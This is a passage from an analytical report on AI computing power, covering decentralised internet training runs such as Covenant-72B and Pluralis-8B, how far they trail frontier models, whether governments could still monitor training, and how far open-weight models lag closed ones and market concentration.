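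The thresholds below are rough calculations. An H100 can generate at most about 200 tokens per second for one user of an 8-billion-parameter model, and a person reads about five per second, so generation could be about 40 times slower and still keep up with the reader in a live conversation.

| Method | Latest cost | Use | Tolerable cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | About 5,000–20,000 times, estimated from You and colleagues | Live conversation | About 40 times |
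| | | Sorting 300 short texts overnight on one chip | Already met |
| Multi-party computation | About 330 times (*FuseFSS*, without preparation) to 30,000 times (*EncFormer*) | Live conversation | About 40 times, including network delays |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | 41–50 times (Solberg), 72–94 times (Help Net Security) | Proving one reply in 1,000 | About 100 times, for 10% extra computing |
| | | Proving every reply | Perhaps 2 times |
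| Secure hardware | Less than 10% | Everyday services | Already met |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | About five years of model quality, for the privacy part | Shared models for narrow tasks | Depends on the accuracy needed |

Overnight processing is practical because sorting a text into "urgent" or "not urgent" needs only one token of output. At 94.5 seconds per text, a single chip can process about 300 texts in eight hours. Continuous verification of training has the strictest limit on overhead, probably a few percent, because a method that doubled the cost of a frontier run would add billions of dollars.

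## Training runs over the internet

Encryption and secure hardware can let many parties use or improve a model together, but they don't supply the computing power to train a large one. Decentralised training would pool that power from many owners over the internet. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) argued that this was practically feasible for large models, and said that most people believed otherwise. Long works at Pluralis Research, one of several start-ups that have since tried decentralised training.

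These start-ups have now trained models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the method works at that size. It is less clear whether anyone can assemble enough machines to train a model near the frontier, or how much control the organisers keep over a run that is open to everyone.

### The bandwidth problem

The simplest way to share training among several machines is to give each one a full copy of the model and a different part of the data. After each batch, every machine calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. The machines average their gradients and all make the same change, which keeps their copies identical.

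In a data centre, sending the gradients and receiving the averages takes a moment. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this exchange would take over a typical home connection, which uploads about 60 megabits per second. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, each exchange would move about 43 trillion bits at 32 bits per number and take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the run would take about 5,000 years. For each exchange to finish within ten minutes, the model could have at most about 600 million parameters.

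### Synchronising less often

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues presented in 2023, lets the machines work alone for long periods, much as in federated learning. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All machines start with the same weights.
2. Each machine trains on its own data for a fixed number of "inner steps", without contacting the others.
3. Each machine subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is called a pseudo-gradient, because it does the job of a gradient but summarises many steps.
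4. The machines exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
5. In the "outer step", every machine applies the average to the starting weights, and the next round begins from there.

Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after the inner steps it is 0.90 on machine A and 0.96 on machine B. The pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. In the simplest version of the outer step, both machines start the next round at 0.93.

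The copies drift apart during the inner steps, so the method is not equivalent to ordinary training and can produce a worse model. But according to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 inner steps per round with only a small loss of quality. That cuts communication by a factor of 500, which would reduce the 5,000 years to ten.

The loss of quality grows as more machines join. Using eight machines instead of one lowers quality as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. This assumes that every further eightfold increase in machines multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, and nobody has tested DiLoCo on anywhere near 10,000 machines.

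### Sending less each time

Engineers can also shrink the updates. Quantisation rounds each number to fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so engineers often add error feedback, in which each machine stores what it left out and adds it to later updates.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, use a method called SparseLoCo that combines all three techniques with DiLoCo's rounds. At the end of each round, every machine does the following:

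1. It takes its new pseudo-gradient and adds 95% of the record of what it left out earlier.
2. It divides the result into blocks of 4,096 numbers and selects the 64 largest in each block, ignoring plus and minus signs.
3. It rounds those 64 numbers to 2 bits each and sends them.
4. It subtracts what it sent from the full result and keeps the difference as its new record.

All machines then average the updates and subtract the average, multiplied by a learning rate, from the shared weights.

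With error feedback, a machine can eventually send changes that are small but persistent. Suppose a number has to reach 1.0 to be among the 64 largest, and every round produces a change of 0.3 for a certain weight. The weight's running total grows from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the machine sends it in the fourth round.

An uncompressed block takes 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits. A compressed block keeps 64 numbers, each with 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, and so takes 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits. This is the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Their machines also synchronise only once every 30 steps, so each uploads about 4,400 times less than it would in ordinary training.

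### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The run was permissionless, meaning anyone who followed the protocol could take part without an organiser's approval. However, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. Each round used updates from up to 20 participants, with an average of 16.9, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point during the run.

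Each round had 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. By comparison, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, reached about 82%. It used DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit rounding, and trained on at most 112 Nvidia H100 chips. Its organisers chose who could take part.

The reported connection speeds seem inconsistent with the 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other participants would take about ten minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes per second, but the connections would then be eight times as fast and less like those in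 most homes.

Downloads also grow with the number of participants, because each participant fetches everyone else's update. With a thousand participants, each would download about 2 terabytes per round. SparseLoCo in this form suits a few dozen well-equipped participants better than a large crowd.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers science, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande test common sense about everyday situations.

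| Model | Where it trained | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |
| Consilience (40B, first run) | Internet | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| LLM360 K2 (65B) | Data centre | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | Data centre | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |

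Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier internet-trained models. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Consilience, a model from the start-up Nous Research, did no better than that, and INTELLECT-1 did only slightly better. Covenant-72B also comes close to the two models trained in data centres, although Llama-2-70B trained on nearly twice as many tokens.

However, Llama 2 dates from 2023 and K2 from 2024. Training data have improved since then, which probably helped Covenant-72B, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't control for differences in data. The comparison shows that a run over the internet can produce a normal model for its size, but not that the model is competitive today. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B solved 63.9% of the school-level word problems in GSM8K, against 79.0% for the chat version of K2.

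### Pluralis-8B and splitting a model into stages

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo need every participant to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each machine holds only a slice. The team used it to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, on 500 billion tokens between 14 May and 23 June 2026.

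The model has 32 layers, divided into seven consecutive stages. A coordinating program called a trainer sends a piece of text to a machine with the first stage, receives the intermediate result, passes it to a machine with the second stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the error. The trainer then goes through the same machines in reverse order, and each one works out how to change its own layers. Several machines hold copies of each stage, so trainers can give faster machines more work and skip any that have gone offline.

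The intermediate results are normally too large to send quickly over the internet. Each token produces 5,120 numbers, so a text of 4,096 tokens produces about 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to cross a 200-megabit connection. Agora restricts the model so that everything a layer adds lies in a space of about 51 dimensions, which is shared with all stages in advance. The sender transmits about 51 coordinates per token, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 100, and the receiver reconstructs the full 5,120 numbers exactly.

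Machines with copies of the same stage also have to keep those copies consistent. Every 20 steps they average 5% of their weights in the background while training continues, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps.

In total, 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Contributors needed a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. At most about 60 could take part at once, and membership changed constantly, with 669 arrivals and 607 departures. When many contributors left at the same time around step 40,000, the model briefly got worse, then recovered without anyone intervening.

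For each unit of advertised chip speed, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100 chips training a model of similar size. This 37% loss in efficiency is a modest drawback if the machines would otherwise sit idle, but a serious one for anyone who has to buy or rent them.

The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre, although the reference run did slightly better and lasted only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Both runs used the same compression, so the comparison measures the damage from unreliable machines, not from compression. In experiments on a smaller model, the team found no harm from restricting the layers in this way.

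Larger models should suit Agora better in one respect, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation within them, which leaves more time to send each result. But a larger model may need more stages, and every stage adds a trip across the internet. Avraham and colleagues also found that lookups in the network's shared directory became about ten times slower when outside contributors joined, so coordination could become a problem before bandwidth does.

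### How far these runs are from the frontier

A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training process calculates the correction. The last two columns compare the results with Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and GPT-5 (a speculative 6.6 × 10²⁵).

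| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | V4 Pro used | GPT-5 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 160 times as much | 1,100 times |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 34 times | 230 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 20 times | 140 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 380 times | 2,600 times |

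Avraham and colleagues measured a slightly higher figure for Pluralis-8B, 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. At that run's average speed, training GPT-5 would take about 235 years. Covenant-72B's published settings imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At that speed, training GPT-5 would take about 30 years and training V4 Pro about four and a half.

The gap also appears in capability scores. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its capabilities index, while the best public models of November 2026 score about 174. But a model trained in the ordinary way at around the same time as INTELLECT-1, with similar computation, scored about the same. The gap therefore seems to be due much more to a lack of computing power than to training over the internet.

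Reinforcement learning may be easier to run over the internet than the initial training on text. In this later phase, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Generating attempts takes most of the chip time and needs little communication, since a machine can keep working with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 combined attempts from more than 800 nodes to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model.

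Kryś, Sharma and Egan (*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025) cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They caution that this might reflect general problems with reinforcement learning rather than the decentralised method. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

### Whether decentralised runs could catch up

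Epoch AI finds that the computation used in decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the computation used in frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

The 2026 runs suggest that this pace may be hard to keep up. The largest runs in Epoch's review used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so another year of 20-fold growth would mean a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B used about one twenty-fifth of that, and Pluralis-8B used much less. But Pluralis admitted only small graphics cards, as a test, so its run doesn't show the most computing power that anyone could have assembled.

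Growth from a very small base is also easier than the growth that would have to follow. Epoch AI uses two precedents to estimate how large such a network could become. One is Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than V4 Pro used and about a third of GPT-5's total.

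This estimate assumes that training could use the network's full speed. Pluralis-8B used about 24% of its chips' advertised speed, and at that rate the total would fall to about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kryś and colleagues also warn that protein simulation differs so much from AI work that its FLOP count doesn't translate directly.

The other precedent is Bitcoin, whose network pays people to run machines. Epoch AI values those machines and their infrastructure at about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Long instead uses Bitcoin's electricity consumption, which averaged about 17 gigawatts in 2022, and concludes that decentralised networks could outgrow any single company. The estimates differ because a gigawatt of AI chips costs far more than a gigawatt of Bitcoin machines. Money seems the better measure, since Bitcoin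 machines can't train a model and somebody would have to buy AI chips instead.

Plenty of suitable chips already exist. Epoch AI counts the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre held less than 2% of that total. Some chips are idle at times, but large companies own many of them and have little reason to lend them to a competitor.

Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger decentralised training runs, but that such projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as frontier runs use this decade. It expects them to remain some way behind the frontier and perhaps to produce larger open-weight models than would otherwise exist.

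### Who controls a decentralised run

Outsiders supplied most of the machines for these runs, but the organisers kept a great deal of control.

In the Covenant-72B run, a program called a validator chose which participants' updates to use. In each round, it tested a sample of updates by checking whether they improved the model's predictions on small batches of text. It penalised participants whose updates helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, since this suggested that they were copying others. It also rescaled unusually large updates so that no participant could dominate the average. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator used those from an average of 16.9.

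These are sensible defences against cheating, but whoever sets the validator's rules can exclude people. Participants also had to upload their updates to storage run by Cloudflare, which could have cut them off. The validator ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards people for AI-related work, so the people who govern Bittensor also had some influence. Covenant AI chose the model's design and training data, and changed the learning rate partway through when progress slowed.

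Pluralis kept even more control. A service called the Authorizer checked each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, assigned it to a stage and issued a short-lived credential. Pluralis could expel a participant by not renewing the credential. People asked to join from 612 internet addresses, and 404 of those addresses were never admitted, mostly because the run was full. Avraham and colleagues call the run permissionless, but participants needed Pluralis's permission to join and to stay.

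Only Pluralis's own machines held the first and last stages, and only they averaged the weights. Pluralis also ran four machines in each of the five middle stages and regularly saved copies of the weights to the cloud. Altogether it operated about 44 of the roughly 104 machines active at any time. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights. This was true of the contributors, but Pluralis could have assembled the whole model. Elsewhere they acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized".

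It makes technical sense to have reliable machines average the weights, because if a machine disappears during averaging, all the copies of that stage miss part of the update. A network without an organiser would have to get the same reliability from strangers' machines, and none of these runs tested that.

### Weights that nobody can collect

If participants can download the finished model, so can people who contributed nothing, and the participants have no way to earn back their costs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the model inside the network, which could then charge for access and pay its contributors.

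Even if the model is split into stages, an attacker could still collect them all by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. The proposed defence keeps changing the stages in ways that cancel out. Suppose one stage multiplies its input by 4 and the next by 3, so together they multiply by 12. The network picks a random number, say 2, multiplies the first stage by it and divides the next stage by it. The stages now multiply by 8 and 1.5, which still makes 12. A later change by a factor of 5 turns them into 40 and 0.3. An attacker who copied the first stage before that change and the second stage after it would get 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 instead of 12, so the copied stages wouldn't work together.

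The real system uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and the machines delete each matrix after applying it. In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on quality if the system also kept a high-precision copy of the weights. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to the time needed to run the model. An attacker with mismatched stages could repair them by further training, but in the tests this training took at least 60% of the computation needed to train the model from scratch.

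Long and colleagues simulated all this on a single machine and assumed that most participants are honest. They also warn that such a model would pose a safety problem because nobody could inspect its weights or switch it off. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor how it behaves.

An unextractable model affects the distribution of power very differently from an open-weight one, because its users depend on the network. Whoever controls the network's rules can raise the price or refuse service. If a single company controls them, the arrangement is not very different from a closed model.

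### Whether governments could still monitor training

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on frontier training needing large data centres, which are easy to find. The checks on a pacing agreement described in the previous section, for example, need a nearly complete count of a developer's chips. Such a count would be impossible if thousands of strangers could train a frontier model together.

Kryś and colleagues describe several ways this could go wrong. A developer might split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough computation to trigger a legal threshold. It would be hard to tell that the pieces belonged to the same run, because they would rarely synchronise. INTELLECT-1's machines, for example, contacted each other only about once every 38 minutes. And a government that discovered a dangerous run on a network with no central point of control would have nobody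 to order to stop it.

One reply is that few organisations have enough chips to train a frontier model. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power, even counting all their sites together. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts. This argument works well for a company that spreads its chips over many sites, but it doesn't cover a large group of people who each own one chip.

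An organiser could hardly recruit enough people in secret to train a model on the scale of GPT-5 over the internet. At the speed of the Pluralis-8B run, matching GPT-5's training computation in 100 days would take about 90,000 machines of the same kind, even if adding machines caused no loss of efficiency. Kryś and colleagues also point out that the new methods reduce the need for fast connections but not for chips, so export controls on chips would still have an effect.

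At present, a government that notices a run could probably stop it by giving orders to the company that runs the validator or the Authorizer, or to the company that stores the updates. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training protocol was fully decentralised by 2025, but some developers are aiming for that. Removing those last points of control would better protect participants from the organiser and, for the same reason, from the state, which might then notice a run without being able to stop it.

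The objection is also stronger for models behind the frontier. Better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability, so a decentralised run might reach a dangerous level years after the frontier had passed it. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects set a lower limit on the size of model that regulators can hope to control by watching large data centres. Transformer adds that a shift towards reinforcement learning could weaken monitoring further, because reinforcement learning needs less communication between sites.

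### The same methods in large companies

Large companies already train single models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed" training, because one company coordinates the run, and reserve "decentralised" for runs on machines that a community contributes. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

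The main attraction of spreading a training run across sites is access to electricity, because few places can supply 10 gigawatts to one site. Epoch AI sketches a run that would draw this much power across 23 sites in the eastern United States. About 4,800 kilometres of private fibre-optic cable would let the sites exchange full gradients after every batch in about a quarter of a second, without DiLoCo or heavy compression. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Such a run could reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

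Better methods for training over slow connections are therefore unlikely to close the gap by themselves, because large companies can combine any useful method with far more chips and much better cables. Decentralised projects would benefit more from something the largest companies can't easily copy, such as access to idle machines or to private data that its owners won't give to a big company.

### What a larger run would need

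Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both learned while real participants came and went, so they count as genuine demonstrations, but each shows only part of what supporters want. Covenant-72B was a respectable size but relied on a few dozen participants with data-centre hardware. Pluralis-8B was trained on ordinary graphics cards, but it was small and its organiser ran over 40% of the machines. A run with Covenant's size, Pluralis's hardware and no privileged organiser would be much stronger evidence.

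To match V4 Pro, such a run would need at least 20 times as much computation as Covenant-72B, and better models would be available by the time it finished. The people supplying the extra chips would expect something in return. Bitcoin attracted $30 billion of equipment because miners could sell the coins they earned. A training network has to spend the money first and then produce a model that customers prefer to cheaper or better ones from large companies. Users don't need to pay the network for an open-weight model they can download, so the network would have to rely on subsidies or speculation in its tokens, or keep the model closed and rent it out.

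## Market data on open-weight models and local hardware

No training run distributed over the internet has come near the frontier, but some companies that publish their models' weights have come much closer. Researchers can measure how far these open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and that gap is the most direct evidence of how quickly AI capabilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them.

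### How to measure a lag

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, researchers find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model on a test, then count the time between the two releases. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index. In June 2026, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51, a level OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the gap in capability is large, if the best closed models have just improved sharply.

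The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the numbers that best fit all the known scores. The developers chose a single scale for simplicity and acknowledge that ways of combining benchmarks remain largely untested.

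Epoch AI gives a score of 151.6 to Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier and scored 153.5. This suggests a lag of five months, but the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A score of 149.9 would match GPT-5 and put the lag at more than eight months, while 155.5 would match GPT-5.3 Codex and put it at about two and a half months. An average over several models is therefore much more informative than any single lag.

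### The lags so far

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first figures for hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives two more recent lags, for hacking and for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

| Test | Open models | Lag | Source |
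|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | Up to October 2025 | About 3 months (7 points) | Epoch AI |
| Epoch's general index | January to May 2026 | About 4 months (8 points) | Epoch AI |
| AISI's hacking tests | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Epoch's hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
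| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking, so its lag on this task was longer than AISI's headline range of four to seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to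 carry out a long plan.

The lag has shrunk since 2023, but it isn't clear whether it is still shrinking. Open models took over a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the WeirdML benchmark. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the general gap at four to eight months in late 2025, using outside data. But Epoch's average has since risen from three months to four. AISI also warned that its 2026 result didn't show whether open models would reproduce the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. GLM-5.3 apparently had not, since Epoch places it at the level closed models had reached before that jump.

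Epoch AI's gaps in points suggest longer lags than its averages in months. It finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap should take nearly seven months to close, not four. The difference may partly arise because a lag covers only the time up to an open model's release, and closed models continue to improve before the next one arrives.

### Models that run on one graphics card

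Most people can't run the best open models at home. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up about 118 gigabytes, while Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes for its weights, so it fits easily on the card.

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, performed as well as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 71% on a test of graduate-level science questions. The first frontier model to score at least that high was OpenAI's o1, released nearly eight months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index, the Qwen3 model matched one released six months before it.

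Epoch's list from late November 2026 includes no newer figure for consumer cards, so the lag may no longer be 6 to 12 months. Since the earlier figure, the leading models have moved towards long tasks that involve using tools and keeping track of a lot of information. These tasks require memory as well as ability, and a gaming card has little memory to spare.

### Why the real gap may be larger

Developers can train a model to score highly on well-known tests without making it equally good at other work. Epoch AI considers this more likely for small open models and warns that their real-world lag may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The trend is similar in both, but the public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's average lag of four months,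 the actual lag would be nearly eight months.

To keep the questions in private tests secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, which may run them badly and make them look worse than they are. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

Open models look better when judged on practical work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025. However, they consider GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. This is the judgement of industry analysts rather than the result of a controlled test, but it concerns work that customers pay for.

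### What closes the gap

Trailing developers catch up partly by reading about, or working out, what the leader did. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its training method, which other developers could then copy.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is a more direct route, but it may copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than any earlier open model but much worse than the leading American models. It suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so their outputs would contain few good examples to learn from.

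Falling costs help every developer that trails the frontier. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate the price roughly halves in four months, so if an open model takes that long to match a closed one, the same performance should by then cost about half as much, whether or not the model is open.

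The computation needed to train an equally good model is also falling, but how fast is disputed. Epoch estimates that V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5 about eight months later with roughly a seventh of the computation. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computation needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold a year. One critic replied that this estimate depends on models such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are unusually easy to match with less computation.

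### Concentration from chips to distribution

Open weights remove one source of dependence on large companies, but users still need chips, data centres and somewhere to find the models. Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market, according to the Reuters story *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV. Its competitors include AMD and Google, which designs chips with Broadcom. TSMC in Taiwan makes the leading chips for all these companies, so production is more concentrated than design.

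Data centres are less concentrated than chip manufacturing, but Heim and Pilz estimate that only about a dozen companies have enough computing power for a frontier training run. Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2019, so the computing power needed for such a run also keeps rising.

According to a widely quoted estimate, three providers account for 88% of the AI that American companies use through APIs (connections that let a company's software call a model on the provider's servers). The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) takes this figure from a 2025 report by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic and so benefits if closed providers look dominant. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the Forum's paper, works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, so he benefits if readers find that dominance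 alarming.

The figure may still be roughly right for American companies' use of models through APIs, which is what it covers. A company that runs an open model on its own machines may make no API calls to an outside provider, so the estimate probably misses much of this local use, which matters most here. It also leaves out individuals and every other country.

Developers publish and download open models mainly through the website of one company, Hugging Face. UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face* cites Nvidia's figures for Hugging Face of more than 18 million users, over 200,000 companies and at least 3 million models.

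### OpenAI's dispute with Cursor

Cursor is a popular programming tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new ones in the meantime. OpenAI doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Elon Musk had admitted in court that xAI trained its models on OpenAI's outputs.

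Competition limited the threat that OpenAI's departure posed to Cursor. OpenAI's models made up only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, and within hours Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude on Cursor. Users could also have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but this wouldn't have worked for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*.

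OpenAI extended Cursor's access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models. BusinessToday's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build* mentions stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, but neither company has disclosed the financial terms.

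The case shows that a supplier of closed models can threaten to withdraw them at eleven weeks' notice, and that a rich customer with other suppliers can negotiate. A small company that depended on one model would have had much less bargaining power. Suppliers also routinely retire closed models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists GPT-5 and o3 for withdrawal on 11 December 2026, and says that from 1 December Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 to newer models that may answer differently.

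Cursor built one of its models, Composer 2, on the open model Kimi K2.5. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, can't take those weights back, but US political pressure may still lead Cursor to stop using them. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models.

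### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of about $150 million. Nvidia was presumably paying more for the company's position and future than for its present income. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to all models, clouds and types of chip.

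Nvidia expects to close the purchase in the first half of 2027, and the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to the Reuters story. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Huang resigned in November, which raises questions about the deal and about Nvidia's support for open models.

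Nvidia has a good reason to keep the site open, because every organisation that runs its own model needs chips. It has less reason to treat competing chips equally. Without removing any models, it could make them easier to run on Nvidia hardware, for instance, or rank those that suit its hardware higher in search results. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, and developers could publish elsewhere, but a new site would need to attract 18 million users to be as useful.

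### Who pays for open models

A developer spends millions of dollars or more on training and earns nothing when someone downloads the weights. It can sell access to the model on its own servers, but any other company with chips can offer the same model for less. Prices are already low. AISI calculated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Low prices are good for users but leave developers little money to train the next model.

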